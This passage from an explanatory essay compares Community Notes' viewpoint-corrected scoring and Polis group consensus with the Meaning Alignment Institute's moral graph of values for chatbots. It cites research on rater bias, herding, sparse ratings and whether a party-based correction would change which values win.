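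The result depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. Suppose the first side is at 0.6 and the second at −1.4, so that the average voter is at zero. A's general helpfulness is now 0.07 and B's is still 0.05, so A wins by the same two points as in the pooled vote. Both scales predict the votes perfectly, so we can't tell from the votes which is right. In X's system the penalties determine where zero falls, and it need not be halfway between left and right. Researchers who know each voter's party can instead average the two parties' approval rates, which means choosing to count the parties equally, however many voters each supplied.

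Polis has a different method. As Wojcik and colleagues describe it, the platform sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and promotes statements with high group-informed consensus, meaning agreement across the groups. The measure multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small adjustment for groups that have cast few votes. Multiplying penalises one-sided support more than averaging does, as a third value, C, shows:

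| Value | First side | Second side | Pooled vote | Average of the two sides | Product of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 72% | 60% | 0.27 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | 100% | 45% | 83.5% | 72.5% | 0.45 |

C has a higher average than B but a lower product. To limit one-sided support, X has a separate rule that a note must now also have a viewpoint score within 0.5 of zero (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026).

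### Whether the correction picks better notes

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users outside the programme potentially misleading tweets with or without a note. Notes picked by the viewpoint model made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. The notes' helpfulness ratings also rose, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

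The team had used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way usually does less well on new data. In the next survey, in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though the researchers also included some notes that scored too low for display. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, so the public was still divided by party over notes that contributors had agreed on despite their own disagreements.

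Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after X dropped the majority rule in February 2022. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, although they rated one another more negatively overall. Ten outside evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. Neither this rise nor the change in the notes' estimated general helpfulness was statistically significant. The study is better evidence that dropping the rule affected how contributors behaved than that it improved the notes.

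The Community Notes model seems to find political disagreement without being given data on it. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed about 1.9 million notes and compared the model's viewpoint scale with independent estimates of people's politics in 13 countries. The scale matched the main political divide in all of them. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about the same share of notes on Democratic members' posts fell on the other.

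The drawback is that X displays few notes on divisive subjects. Only 12% of notes that called a post misleading reached helpful status. Around the 2024 US presidential election, the figure was 6.9% for notes about the election and 14.7% for all notes, while 39% of notes about scams and impersonation reached that status. A low score can therefore mean that a note is bad or that its subject divides people. If researchers chose values for a chatbot this way, they would probably get more from the homework question than from the abortion question, where guidance is harder to agree on.

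The model may also need more than one viewpoint scale. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two scales. The second scale clearly improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, and a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press.

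Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The notes in the second group scored low on general helpfulness whether the model had one scale or two, so some may be worse notes. But people can still disagree along other lines when the political left and right agree.

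Grouping voters by party could hide a similar divide in the moral graph, since the votes on a religious card may come mostly from religious people in both parties. An analyst could check this by grouping voters by how religious their own cards were.

### How raters and sparse data affect the score

The quality of the score depends on the ratings, which the programme's rules influence. In September 2022, X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual status, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that raters in the smaller camp then moved towards the majority. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between how they rated a note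 and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

That fall alone would look like growing impartiality. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that people were instead anticipating the verdict, and they support this by showing that early users' viewpoints shifted further than newcomers' did. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so other changes in who used X and how may have contributed. If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right about the cause, some of the approval from the smaller camp adds no information, just as the neighbour's vote adds none if he always votes the same way as the father. The moral graph trial didn't reward anyone for agreeing, which is one advantage it has over X.

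Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. In larger simulations, where ratings were as unevenly spread as on X, it withheld more than 40% of helpful notes under every condition they tried, even with only honest raters. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The real rates could differ, since the simulated raters followed rules chosen by the researchers. But the algorithm can be accurate with plentiful ratings and still make many mistakes with the ratings a platform gets.

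The moral graph trial had far fewer votes. Each participant judged only nine items (three stories and six cards), which is too few to estimate a person's viewpoint reliably. X's software ignores anyone with fewer than ten ratings. But the trial recorded party affiliation, so an analyst can put party into the model directly.

### Whether the moral graph needs a correction

The Meaning Alignment Institute considered bridging mathematics but called it "unnecessary here". Its software drew arrows where few voters thought the change went the wrong way. The Institute described the resulting moral graph as already "a bridging result" because cross-party agreement appeared even though the software did not favour arrows that both parties supported.

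Klingefjord and colleagues also object to bridging itself. They argue that people's values improve as they learn, and that choosing the values that the most diverse people share would select "the fat middle of wisdom" and miss its leading edge. They add that the statements that do best on Polis are often vague or vapid, such as a rule that tells a model to choose the response with the most good qualities.

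The concern about vagueness is justified. A vague rule that everyone can accept would have a viewpoint score near zero and a high general helpfulness score, so correcting for viewpoint would not lower its rating. But an ordinary majority vote would favour it too. X has less of this problem because a note has to say what is wrong with a particular post. Values cards are also more specific than most Polis statements, although the trial's chatbot had removed many of the conclusions that parties fight over. The vagueness of the winners seems to depend more on what people are rating than on how the software counts the ratings.

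The objection about the fat middle applies to choosing cards by how widely people approve of them. A researcher could instead apply the correction to the votes on each transition. The arrows would still run from less wise values to wiser ones, and PageRank could still follow them to a value that few people had thought of at the start. The correction would only change how strongly a set of votes supports an arrow.

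The institute's confidence in the graph is a reason to make the correction, because if Republicans and Democrats really agree about nearly every transition, the viewpoint scores will be close to zero and the arrows will stay where they are. If some arrows depend mostly on one party's support, total votes can't show it, since 72% approval could mean 72% of both parties or 90% of one and 30% of the other. The trial's limits on open opposition make a split that wide less likely but don't rule out smaller ones.

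Some evidence from X suggests how an early consensus can mislead. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (January 2026) examined notes that X displayed and later withdrew. It attributes many of the withdrawals to unfavourable ratings that a small group of people with dissimilar views gave after the notes appeared. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those people, the withdrawn notes' scores rose substantially. An arrow based on about 20 votes could similarly look secure because the people likely to object never saw the story.

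### Agreement that the viewpoint term leaves in

Correcting for party would still not show whether voters were judging impartially or agreeing with what they already believed. The viewpoint term removes only the agreement that differs between the two sides. If most Republicans and most Democrats already believed in curiosity before they read about the parent and the homework, their approval would count as general helpfulness.

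An analyst could get closer by grouping voters by their own values instead of their parties. Suppose voters whose value is discipline are at −1 and those whose value is curiosity are at +1, and they vote with the hypothetical probabilities used earlier for the father and the teacher. If curiosity is wiser, 60% of the discipline group and 95% of the curiosity group say yes, so the average is 77.5% and the viewpoint score is 17.5 percentage points. If curiosity isn't wiser, 20% and 80% say yes, so the average falls to 50% and the viewpoint score rises to 30 points.

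Here the viewpoint score measures partiality towards one's own value. A score based on party would miss that partiality if the father and the teacher were both Democrats. The average is evidence about which value is wiser, but to interpret it we need to know roughly how often each group would approve of a change for the worse, which neither X's model nor Polis's measure estimates.

### Mistakes that both sides make

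Approval from both sides protects against mistakes that only one side would make, but a mistake that both sides make raises i(n) just as real helpfulness would. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a test in which language models checked Community Notes on health for relevance and correctness before judging whether they were helpful. Of the notes that people had rated helpful, 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Some cited sources that had little connection with their claims, and Republican and Democratic raters may both trust a citation without opening it. Two human experts then reviewed 89 notes that the models had found relevant but incorrect, and worked out what had gone wrong in each.

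A well-written transition story could have the same effect. If it led 75% of each party to approve of a change for the worse, the viewpoint score would be zero and average approval would be 75%, so the new value would beat value B in the earlier example.

Researchers can check a note against its sources, ask professional fact-checkers or test whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs. They have no comparable check for the trial's stories. They could follow families who tried discipline or curiosity and see whether the homework got done, but this would not settle how much a parent should care about homework.

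Giving more weight to skilled raters doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes weighting people by how much their ratings reveal about a note's quality beyond what their viewpoints explain. An expert who notices a flaw that most raters miss would gain influence once later ratings supported her. The proposal depends on the consensus eventually moving towards the expert's position as accurate information spreads. That is plausible for a false claim about a vaccine, but much less certain for a participant who thinks the girl should follow her church's teaching rather than her own conscience, because the participant could be right and still never persuade the majority.
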